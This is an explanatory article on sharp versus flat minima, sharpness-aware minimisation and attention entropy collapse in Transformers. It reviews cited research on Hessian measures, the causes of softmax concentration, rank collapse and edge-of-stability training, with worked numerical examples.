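# Sharpness-aware minimisation and attention entropy collapse in Transformer models

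## What do sharpness, generalisation and attention entropy mean?

The Transformer is the neural-network architecture behind today's large language models, and engineers also use it to classify images, recognise speech and forecast time series. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central operation, self-attention, computes a new vector for each input token (a word fragment, a patch of an image or one variable of a time series) as a weighted average over all the tokens.

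During training, a Transformer's attention can narrow until each token attends almost entirely to a single token. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, named this entropy collapse. The network can also settle at a sharp minimum, a point where a small change to its weights greatly increases its loss. To avoid sharp minima, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that searches for weights where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. Testing whether the two problems are connected, and how SAM affects each, requires measurable definitions of sharpness and attention entropy.

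### Training loss, test loss and generalisation

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them on a set S of examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y. A loss function ℓ scores the network's output on each example. For numerical answers it is usually the squared error, and for categories the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The training loss is the average score:

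L(w) = (1/|S|) Σ ℓ(w; x, y), summed over the examples in S.

An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam lowers L in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and moves the weights downhill.

The test loss is the same average over examples that the optimiser never saw. Generalisation means how well a trained model does on such data. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses the statistical terms empirical risk, for the average loss on the available sample, and expected risk, for the average loss over the distribution that the data come from. Nobody can compute the expected risk, but the test loss estimates it.

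A low training loss does not guarantee a low test loss. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, point out that modern networks have enough capacity to fit even randomly labelled data, which has no pattern to learn. Less extreme cases are common. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, and those with lower training loss were less accurate on unseen images. ResNet-152, a convolutional network, had a training loss of 0.86 and an accuracy of 78.5%. The Transformer ViT-B/16 had a loss of 0.65 and an accuracy of 74.6%, and Mixer-B/16, which replaces attention with simpler layers, had a loss of 0.45 and an accuracy of 66.4%.

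Wilson gives a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose the data lie on a straight line and the model is a high-order polynomial. Many settings of the coefficients fit every training point exactly, but most of them are wrong between the points. How well the model generalises depends on which of these fits the training procedure finds. Flatness is one proposed sign of a fit that generalises well.

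### Sharp and flat minima

A network with a single weight w might have a bowl-shaped training loss, L(w) = ½a(w − w\*)², with its lowest point at w\*. The number a is the second derivative, or curvature. Moving the weight by 0.1 from w\* raises the loss by 0.005 if a is 1 and by 0.5 if a is 100. A minimum with low curvature is called flat, and one with high curvature is called sharp.

Sharpness might matter for generalisation because the test loss is a slightly different curve from the training loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes the intuition that a flat minimum should still have low loss if a mismatch between training and test data slightly perturbs the loss surface. If the test curve in the example has the same shape as the training curve but sits 0.1 to the right, the test loss at the trained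 weight is 0.005 in the flat bowl and 0.5 in the sharp one. This argument relies on the two curves differing only by a small sideways shift, which isn't guaranteed for a real network.

With many weights, the single curvature is replaced by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has one row and one column per weight. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. The eigenvectors of H are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. Researchers mostly summarise H by either its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, or its trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

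The largest eigenvalue λ_max and the trace of the Hessian correspond to two ways of nudging the weights. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss that any nudge of length at most ρ can cause, and near a minimum it is about ½ρ²λ_max. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise under a random nudge. If the nudge adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, the expected rise is about ½σ² times the trace. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives this approximation for a network with zero training loss, with a remainder term for the change in curvature away from the minimum. Away from a minimum, the gradient is no longer zero, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that worst-case sharpness at a small radius then mostly measures the gradient's size.

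λ_max and the trace can disagree about which minimum is sharper. A minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 along its two directions is sharper by λ_max than one with curvatures 60 and 60 (100 against 60), but flatter by the trace (101 against 120). So a claim that a method "finds flatter minima" is incomplete unless the measure is specified. Some rescalings of the weights also change λ_max without changing the network's outputs. Adaptive sharpness corrects for these rescalings by scaling each nudge to the size of the weight.

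In the ImageNet comparison, the measures happened to give the same ranking, with the Transformer sharper than the ResNet. Chen and colleagues found a λ_max of 180 for the ResNet and 739 for the Transformer. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights, the ResNet's training loss rose from 0.86 to 2.39 and the Transformer's from 0.65 to 6.66. The sharper model also had lower accuracy, but the two differ in architecture too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharpness.

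### Where the idea came from

The claim that flat minima generalise better dates from the 1990s. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and again at length in *Flat Minima* (1997), defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Their argument was about information. Weights at a sharp minimum need many digits of precision, while at a flat one many of them can be rough, so a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe. The minimum description length principle holds that models with shorter descriptions generalise better. (*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) credits Hinton and van Camp, in 1993, with a similar suggestion.)

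Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built an algorithm that looks for the largest box of acceptable weights, and tested it on small problems. One problem had 200 noisy training points in two classes, and the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks exceeded that rate by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, while ten networks trained for flatness exceeded it by at most 0.25 points.

Modern theory supports part of the argument. Wilson presents an upper bound on a model's expected risk. With high probability, this risk is at most the empirical risk plus a term that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the model and shrinks as the training set grows. A model with a long description may still generalise well, so the bound does not show that flatness is necessary for good generalisation.

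The idea returned to prominence with Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six image and speech classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but the large-batch networks always did worse on test data, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. They were also far sharper. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss and calculating the relative rise. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the sharpness score was about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. The loss climbed steeply in only a few directions, around 5% of the space, and was fairly flat in the rest.

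In their appendix, the large-batch version of that network recovered its accuracy while remaining sharp. With shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images added, it reached 90.3% on test data, against 89.8% for the small-batch version, but its sharpness score was still 469. A large batch also means fewer weight updates for each pass through the data. Experiments in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the gap in test accuracy to this difference, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of updates can eliminate it. The batch-size results therefore show sharpness and poor test scores occurring together, but don't establish whether either causes the other.

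### Self-attention and its entropy

A self-attention layer takes T tokens as input, each a vector, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. The layer has three trained weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. Multiplying X by these matrices gives each token a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, respectively.

The layer then compares tokens i and j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing this by √d_k, where d_k is the number of components in each vector, gives the logit z_ij. The division keeps logits at a moderate size. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The original Transformer used d_k = 64, so a typical dot product would be around 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without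 this step, large logits would push the next operation into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

That operation is the softmax, which turns the T logits of token i into shares:

A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_l exp(z_il).

Each token's shares are positive and add up to 1. The shares of all T tokens form a T × T table, the attention matrix A, in which row i holds token i's shares. The layer's output for token i is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row i. Transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

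Attention entropy measures how spread out a row is. It is the Shannon entropy of the shares:

Ent(A_i) = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij.

Attention entropy is highest, at ln T, when a row of the attention matrix spreads its weight evenly over all T tokens, and zero when all the weight is on one token. Zhai and colleagues average it over the rows and, when they track it during training, over heads and examples as well.

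*SAMformer* (Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) trained a small forecasting Transformer on a test problem with seven variables, each treated as one token. If a token spreads its attention evenly over all seven, each share is 1/7 and the entropy is ln 7, about 1.95. If it puts 99% on one token and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other six, the entropy is about 0.07, of which the large share contributes about 0.01 and the six small ones together about 0.064.

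| Largest share (the rest split evenly) | Entropy | Fraction of the maximum | Gap between largest and smallest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 1.95 | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 1.59 | 82% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 26% | 4.0 |
| 99% | 0.07 | 4% | 6.4 |

The last column follows from a result in *Learning Less Is More* (2026). An attention row can collapse onto one of N tokens, giving it a share of at least 1 − ε, only if the row's largest and smallest logits differ by at least ln((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε). For seven tokens and a 99% share, that is ln 594, or about 6.4.

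The maximum entropy depends on the number of tokens, so raw entropies from inputs of different lengths are hard to compare. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) therefore divides the entropy by its maximum for the input's length, as in the table's third column.

Entropy collapse differs from rank collapse, in which the representations of all tokens become nearly the same. Three 7 × 7 attention matrices show the difference. If each token attends only to itself, every row has zero entropy, but each token keeps its own value vector, so the outputs do not merge. If every token attends evenly to all seven, entropy is at its maximum and all seven outputs are the same average. If every token attends only to token 3, entropy is zero and the outputs are also identical. High entropy therefore does not by itself show that attention is healthy, and the two failures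 can occur together, as theoretical work cited in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) also finds.

Low attention entropy is not always a fault. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) notes that Zhai and colleagues tie entropy collapse to unstable training, while other researchers consider concentrated attention useful and have designed attention layers to preserve it.

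### The hypothesis

Attention collapses during training, which makes the loss sharp, and a model at a sharp minimum generalises badly. SAM moves the model to a flatter minimum, which improves its performance on new data.

Each link can hold without the others. SAM might lower sharpness without broadening attention, or it might improve test results for reasons largely unrelated to sharpness. An experiment in which SAM lowers sharpness and raises test accuracy therefore does not show that the lower sharpness caused the gain. The next sections examine each link, beginning with attention entropy collapse.

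## Why does attention entropy collapse during training?

Attention entropy falls when the logits in a row of the attention matrix grow further apart. Under the softmax, the ratio between two tokens' attention weights is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so the ratio grows exponentially as the gap grows steadily. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the row's entropy is 0.83, against a maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. Multiplying every logit by five keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the weights to 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%, which lowers the entropy to 0.04.

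In the final softmax of a classifier, the loss pushes the logits up, because small logits give every class about the same probability and the loss cannot fall far until that changes. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2025) found that the output logits grew rapidly in networks that started with small ones. Attention logits are deep inside the network, and the training data give no target values for the attention weights, so the growth of these logits needs another explanation.

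### How low can the entropy go?

Zhai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the entropy of any attention row. It depends on the spectral norm of two matrices, meaning the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector. One is W_K W_Qᵀ, the product of the key and query weights, and the other is XXᵀ, which measures the size of the inputs. Multiplying the two norms gives a combined norm σ, and the theorem then reads:

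Ent(A_i) ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), where β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1))).

The proof finds the row of T logits that gives the lowest attention entropy when the row's Euclidean norm is at most σ. In that row, one logit is σ√(1 − 1/T) and each of the others is −σ/√(T(T − 1)). The gap between them is σ√(T/(T − 1)), so β is the ratio of a small attention weight to the large one. The theorem omits the usual division of the logits by √d_k, and including it divides σ by √d_k.

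For the seven tokens of the forecasting example in the previous section, the limit works out as follows.

| Combined norm σ | Lowest possible entropy | Largest share in that row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 99.99% |

The lower bound on attention entropy falls exponentially with σ once σ is large. Some inputs and weights reach this bound exactly, so the norms alone cannot guarantee a higher one.

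The theorem gives the lowest entropy that the norms allow, and the actual entropy can be far higher. For example, if all seven input tokens are identical, every logit in a row is the same and the entropy stays at 1.95, however large the weights are. Attention must therefore stay spread out when the norms are small, and it can collapse but does not have to when they are large.

The guarantee is also weak for a typical Transformer. Most Transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales each token vector to a standard size. A normalised vector with 768 components has a squared length of about 768, and the spectral norm of XXᵀ is at least that large. If the head has 64-dimensional keys and the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ is 1, σ is at least about 768/√64 = 96, and the lowest entropy the theorem allows is practically zero. Healthy networks also operate in this range, so the theorem cannot predict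 when a particular network will collapse.

### Why do the weights grow?

Zhai and colleagues attribute the growth of the norms partly to Adam, the optimiser used in most Transformer training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so every weight moves by an amount close to the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or small. A wide matrix has more entries moving by about this amount, so its overall update is larger.

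Their Proposition 3.2 makes this precise for a square matrix with w rows. Suppose the gradient of each entry has mean μ and noise variance n². The idealised Adam update for that entry, before multiplying by the learning rate, is μ/√(μ² + n²). The spectral norm of the whole update is then at least

√w · √(1 − the average of n²/(μ² + n²) over all entries).

This follows from the singular values of a matrix, which are its stretching factors along its main directions. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. A matrix with w rows has w singular values, so the largest squared singular value is at least that sum divided by w. If the noise variance equals μ² in every entry, the bound is √(w/2), or about 5.7 for a matrix of width 64 and 19.6 for one of width 768.

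The proposition covers only a single update. Successive updates can cancel, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, counteracts growth. A smaller learning rate would also offset the effect, but Zhai and colleagues point out that it usually gives worse results and that layers of different widths would each need their own rate. They propose σReparam, which stores each matrix's spectral norm as one learned number so that updates to the norm do not depend on width.

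Their experiments fit this account. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image classifier, the entropy of every attention layer fell to near zero and training diverged. In English–German translation, one of three runs with 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers diverged, and its attention entropy collapsed. With 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers and a method designed to stabilise deep networks, two of three runs diverged. In self-supervised image training, the spectral norm of the attention weights grew before the entropy collapsed and accuracy dropped. Large norms, low entropy and instability occurred together in these runs, but Zhai and colleagues say it is unclear whether collapse causes the instability.

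### Does gradient descent itself favour one token?

Adam cannot be the only cause. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* shows that attention can concentrate under plain gradient descent, even when the task does not need it. The analysis simplifies a head to a table of value vectors and a list of logits, both trainable. The output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the softmax of the logits. Different combinations of weights and value vectors can give the same output. For example, the weights can be equal and the value vectors can average to the right answer, or one token can have all the weight and a value vector equal to the right answer.

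The main result concerns a two-class problem with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Let s_i be the share of token i, a_i its logit, and u_i how far its value vector points in the correct direction. If that direction has length 1, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) gives:

- du_i/dt = γ s_i
- da_i/dt = γ s_i (u_i − ū), where ū is the average of all the u values, weighted by the shares.

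The factor γ is positive and shrinks as the loss falls. Suppose three tokens start with equal shares and u values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.1, so the first token's logit rises, the second's doesn't change and the third's falls. The first token now has the largest share, so its u value grows fastest and its logit rises further. The initial gaps between the u values, though small and random, keep widening, and the tokens never change order. In the limit the shares become one-hot, with the token that started ahead getting a share of 1.

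The proof guarantees only slow convergence to this limit, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of training time. The outcome also depends on the loss. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so some gradient always remains to push the tokens apart. With squared error, the output can reach its target, so the gradient vanishes and attention stops concentrating partway. Problems on which training converges more slowly end up with sparser attention.

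Replacing the softmax with a function that acts on each logit separately, such as a sigmoid, removes the effect, because the tokens no longer compete against a shared average. This is consistent with a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter language models trained with matched compute, in which the softmax model put a much larger share of its attention weight on single tokens than the sigmoid model did. The theory assumes one fixed target and a gradient that always points along it, whereas a real head handles many inputs and its value vectors depend on the tokens.

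### How sensitive is the softmax to the spread of its logits?

*Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) traces collapse to the variance of the logits within a row. If the N logits of a row are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a small variance v, the entropy is about ln N − v(N − 1)/(2N). The entropy keeps falling as the variance grows. Hong and Lee sampled rows of 200 logits, for which the maximum entropy is about 5.3, and raised the standard deviation.

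| Standard deviation of the logits | Entropy with softmax | Entropy with ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 5.0 |

The main comparison is the ReLU kernel, which replaces negative query and key components with zero and computes the attention weights from the dot products without an exponential. Scaling up the queries or keys therefore multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

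They also trained networks with each kind of attention. In a language model with about a billion parameters, softmax entropy fell gradually, gradients grew and the loss eventually diverged. The ReLU kernel kept entropy higher and training stable, as did QK-LayerNorm, which normalises queries and keys before taking their dot product. A small network made only of attention layers collapsed even faster on a simple regression task, and its gradients exploded at the same step. Collapse therefore does not require a deep network or the other parts of a Transformer. When they trained the small network with plain stochastic gradient descent at different learning rates, softmax attention was still stable only within a narrow range. Adam may speed up collapse, but these results suggest that collapse can happen without it.

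The variance account is consistent with the bound of Zhai and colleagues. If a row of T logits has Euclidean norm at most σ, its variance is at most σ²/T, so for seven tokens and a combined norm of 5 the variance cannot exceed 3.6. The variance is a closer guide to a row's actual entropy than the norms are. Neither the bound nor the softmax's sensitivity explains why the logits spread out. Possible causes are Adam's large updates and the feedback loop between attention shares and value vectors, and both could operate in the same network.

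The starting weights matter as well. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated that with random query and key weights and very long sequences of unrelated tokens, attention stays close to uniform while the standard deviation of the logits is below √(2 ln T). Above that threshold, a handful of tokens take most of the weight. For T = 200 tokens the threshold is 3.3, which lies between the second and third rows of Hong and Lee's table, where the entropy is already well below its maximum. The threshold is exact only for infinitely long sequences, and in shorter ones the change is gradual. When Giorlandino and Goldt trained a single attention layer on short stories, its entropy quickly fell to near zero with large initial weights, while small ones let the attention pattern develop during training.

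### How does entropy collapse differ from rank collapse?

Rank collapse, in which all tokens become nearly the same, comes from stacking attention layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that it happens in networks made only of these layers. The name refers to the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its rows and is 1 if every row is the same.

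The averaging in each layer shrinks the differences between tokens. More similar tokens produce more similar attention rows, so the next layer mixes them faster. Dong and colleagues proved that, when a network's weights are small enough, the remaining difference is roughly cubed at each layer. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. They observed the same convergence more widely in experiments.

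In real Transformers, skip connections and multi-layer perceptrons counteract this. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps some of its own vector, and Dong and colleagues found that these matter most. Multi-layer perceptrons, small networks that process each token separately, slow the convergence. Some uniformity can remain even with both. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports that, in trained GPT-2 and image-classification Transformers, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens was 1, meaning their vectors pointed in the same direction.

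| | Entropy collapse | Rank collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Each row puts almost all its weight on one token | Rows are often close to uniform |
| Attention matrix | High rank in the runs of Zhai and colleagues | Close to rank 1 when attention is uniform |
| Token mixing | Little averaging, so tokens can stay distinct | Repeated averaging makes tokens alike |
| Gradients | Often very large | Query and key gradients vanish |

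The high rank in the first column was observed in particular runs and does not follow from low entropy, since a matrix with zero entropy can also have rank 1. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest why high rank might be common. They multiplied random low-rank matrices by ever larger constants and applied the softmax. The rank of the result rose, even though scaling did not change the rank of the original matrices. Larger logits can thus make the rows of an attention matrix more distinct.

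Hong and Lee explain the large gradients through the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a sequence of N tokens, this norm is 1 when attention is uniform and √N when every row is one-hot, or about 28 for 768 tokens. The norm appears in an upper bound on how strongly the layer's output responds to its input, so collapse allows larger gradients but doesn't guarantee them. However, the gradient that reaches the logits shrinks as a row approaches one-hot, which makes a collapsed row hard to repair.

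Attention can become too uniform or too concentrated, and avoiding one problem can bring a network closer to the other. As inputs get longer, attention tends to drift towards uniform and the tokens cluster together. Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows slowly with input length counteracts this. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how that works. However, larger logits also lower attention entropy. Giorlandino and Goldt found that a 60-layer Transformer failed to train when its starting weights made attention either too uniform or too concentrated. It trained with small query and key weights and strong skip connections.

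### Is low attention entropy always harmful?

Many tasks require a head to pick out a few tokens and ignore the rest. For example, to report a feature of the largest item in a set, a head should put all its weight on that item. *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* (2024) uses this task to study the opposite of entropy collapse, in which softmax attention spreads out when it should stay sharp.

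Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give the most direct evidence that networks need sparse attention. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with publicly released copies saved throughout training, at five sizes with ten random starts each. Abilities such as repeating a sequence appeared abruptly, at the same time as some heads changed from roughly uniform attention to recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token. They then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first copy that could do a task and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the lack of those patterns had been limiting the model.

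Researchers linked the same change to entropy in a synthetic task where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, so the correct attention pattern was known in advance. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. In the drop they examined closely, the entropy of two heads fell sharply as the heads learned which three bits to use. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the logits, the network learned the task almost immediately.

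Low entropy also appears in training runs that succeed. *$S^3$* (2026) measured attention on the same fixed texts across checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Entropy fell during about the first 2% of training steps, then stayed nearly level. An early fall is therefore a normal part of learning and is not, by itself, evidence of a fault.

A low-entropy attention row can be useful as a way to switch a head off. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight left for the other tokens as an implicit gate that controls how much the head contributes.

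Concentrated attention can make a model's predictions fragile. In a simple classification task where every token revealed the right answer, the polarisation study found that changing one token could easily flip the prediction of a softmax Transformer with one layer and one head. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

The timing of the fall in entropy also matters. *Learning Less Is More* compares training runs of a language model with 270 million parameters. In the ordinary run, attention in the upper half of the network was already sharp after 3% of training, when the lower layers had only just learned the features that the upper layers were comparing. The modified run used a quarter of the usual learning rate for the upper layers' query and key weights for a short period at the start, which delayed the sharpening until 20%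 of training. Final perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, improved from 26.80 to 26.30, and the model reached the ordinary run's final loss with 13% less text. Halving the learning rate of the whole network worsened perplexity to 31.42, so slower training in general does not explain the gain.

The ordinary run also depended heavily on the attention patterns it formed early on. Disabling the upper layers' queries and keys at 3% of training raised its perplexity by 82, compared with only 0.35 in the modified run. A poor early pattern tends to persist because the gradient that could raise another token's share of attention is proportional to that share, which is already tiny. The problem varies with network design. In a network of the same size built like Meta's LLaMA models, the upper layers' attention was less concentrated early in training, and the same change to the learning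 rate improved perplexity by only 0.02.

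## Does entropy collapse make the loss sharp?

In Zhai and colleagues' runs, large weight norms, low attention entropy and unstable training occurred together. High curvature could link the three, because an optimiser becomes unstable when the loss curves too sharply for its step size. Testing that link requires a measure of how much curvature is too much.

### The stability threshold

The one-weight loss L(w) = ½a(w − w\*)², with a > 0, has gradient a(w − w\*), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w − w\* by 1 − ηa. The distance from the minimum shrinks if a is below 2/η. If a is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

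*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1 along two directions. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum along the steeper direction by −0.8, and gradient descent converges. With a step size of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so after 20 steps the weights are about 38 times as far from the minimum in that direction, though they still converge in the other. In a quadratic bowl with many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight bowl, so gradient descent is stable only if the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is below 2/η, where η is the step size.

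Crossing the threshold has milder effects in a real network, whose loss is not a bowl. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and found that λ_max rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value. They call the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. In one run with a step size of 0.01, and so a threshold of 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction once λ_max passed 200. The training loss spiked about 215 steps later and then resumed falling. When they cut the step size mid-run, raising the threshold from 200 to 300, λ_max immediately started to rise again. A network's final λ_max therefore depends partly on its step size.

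Other optimisers have different thresholds. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the next one, which raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the usual β of 0.9. Adam averages recent gradients and gives the newest one a weight of 0.1. This is equivalent to momentum with a step size a tenth as large, so the threshold becomes 38/η. Zhai and colleagues use this value for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately.

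The value 38/η is approximate because its derivation holds Adam's scaling of each weight fixed, while the real scaling changes during training. Also, if Adam divides a weight's gradient by p, stability depends on a/p rather than on the curvature a. Zhai and colleagues describe computing the eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian, without this rescaling, so their comparison with the threshold is only a rough guide.

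### Inducing collapse on purpose

Zhai and colleagues tested the link by forcing attention to collapse in a network that was training normally. They trained the image classifier ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), with a learning rate that rose during warmup and then stayed constant. They divided the attention logits in every layer by a temperature of 1, then cut the temperature to 0.1 at the start of a chosen epoch, which multiplied every logit by ten. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, this lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.0005.

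At the end of each epoch they estimated the five largest eigenvalues of the Hessian from 32,768 training images. They also tracked the entropy of the first attention layer. In further runs they cut the temperature at other epochs or set it to other values at epoch 10.

| Change in temperature | Entropy in the first layer | λ_max | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 0.1 at epoch 10 | Falls to near zero | Above the threshold | Unstable |
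| To 0.1 at epoch 50 | Falls less | Below the threshold | Recovers, but with lower accuracy than the unchanged run |
| To between 0.16 and 1 at epoch 10 | Falls moderately | Below the threshold | Recovers |
| To 100 at epoch 10 | Rises | Below the threshold | Accuracy drops, then recovers |

Cuts at epochs 30 and 80 had a similar effect to the cut at epoch 50. Zhai and colleagues place the epoch-20 run in both the collapsed and the recovered group, so the boundary between the groups is unclear. The early cut must also have raised λ_max further than the late one did, because λ_max crossed the threshold even though the lower learning rate during warmup makes that threshold higher.

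In an ordinary run, low entropy and high curvature could be correlated because a learning rate that is too high causes both, with neither affecting the other. This experiment rules out that explanation. Zhai and colleagues changed only the temperature and left the weights, data and learning-rate schedule as they were, so the instability must have come from the temperature change. The run with a temperature of 100 also shows that a sudden disturbance is not enough to push λ_max over the threshold.

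But the temperature affects more than entropy. Multiplying the logits by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to the query and key weights. The Hessian contains the square of that sensitivity, so this alone can raise some of its entries a hundredfold, whatever happens to the entropy. The experiment therefore shows that larger logits can make the loss sharp, but it cannot separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of scale. The late cuts are weak evidence that entropy itself matters, because the same tenfold change raised λ_max less when entropy fell less, but a network at epoch 50 differs from one at epoch 10 in many other ways. Zhai and colleagues also measured λ_max only once per epoch, which is too infrequent to show whether entropy fell before curvature rose.

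Networks that were not deliberately perturbed provide indirect evidence. If softmax attention creates high curvature, networks that use it should tolerate only small learning rates. Hong and Lee scored their small attention-only network by averaging the gap between the final loss and the best achievable loss over learning rates from 0.00001 to 10. The gap was 2.30 for softmax attention, 1.14 with QK-LayerNorm and 1.03 with the ReLU kernel. This fits the idea that keeping entropy high keeps curvature low, although the score measures stability, not curvature. σReparam, Zhai and colleagues' proposed remedy, scored 2.18, only slightly better than plain softmax.

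### Why are gradients large when the softmax is saturated?

The derivative of token i's attention weight p_i with respect to its own logit is p_i(1 − p_i), and with respect to another token's logit it is −p_i p_j. Both are zero when one token has all the weight, so a fully collapsed row should contribute no gradient to the query and key weights, and the loss should be flat in those directions. This seems to conflict with the very large gradients that Zhai and colleagues and Hong and Lee both report during collapse.

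Part of the answer is that a row must be extremely concentrated before its sensitivity disappears. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derived an exact formula for how much a row can change. If each logit moves by a small amount δ at most, the attention weights can change by a total of θδ/τ, where τ is the temperature and

θ = 4 × the largest value of p(S)(1 − p(S)) over all groups S of tokens.

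Here p(S) is the total attention weight on the group S. θ is 1 if the tokens can be split into two groups with half the weight each, and 0 if one token has all the weight. The row (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) is not uniform but still has θ = 1, because its first two tokens have half the weight. When one token has more than half the weight, θ depends only on that token's weight.

| Largest share | Sensitivity θ/τ at temperature 1 | Sensitivity θ/τ at temperature 0.1 |
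|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 0.04 |

At temperature 1, no row can have a sensitivity above 1. At temperature 0.1, every row whose largest share is below about 97% exceeds that limit. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, rows that were still only partly concentrated after the temperature was cut could therefore have become far more sensitive.

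Emadi also measured θ during the first 2,000 updates of three language models with 774 million parameters each. Average entropy fell from 98.7% to 72.6% of its maximum, but the median row's θ stayed at 0.995 or higher in every layer sampled. A minority of rows, some with a largest share near 90%, became much less sensitive. These runs were short and did not collapse, so they show that attention can concentrate considerably without losing its gradients, but not what happens near zero entropy.

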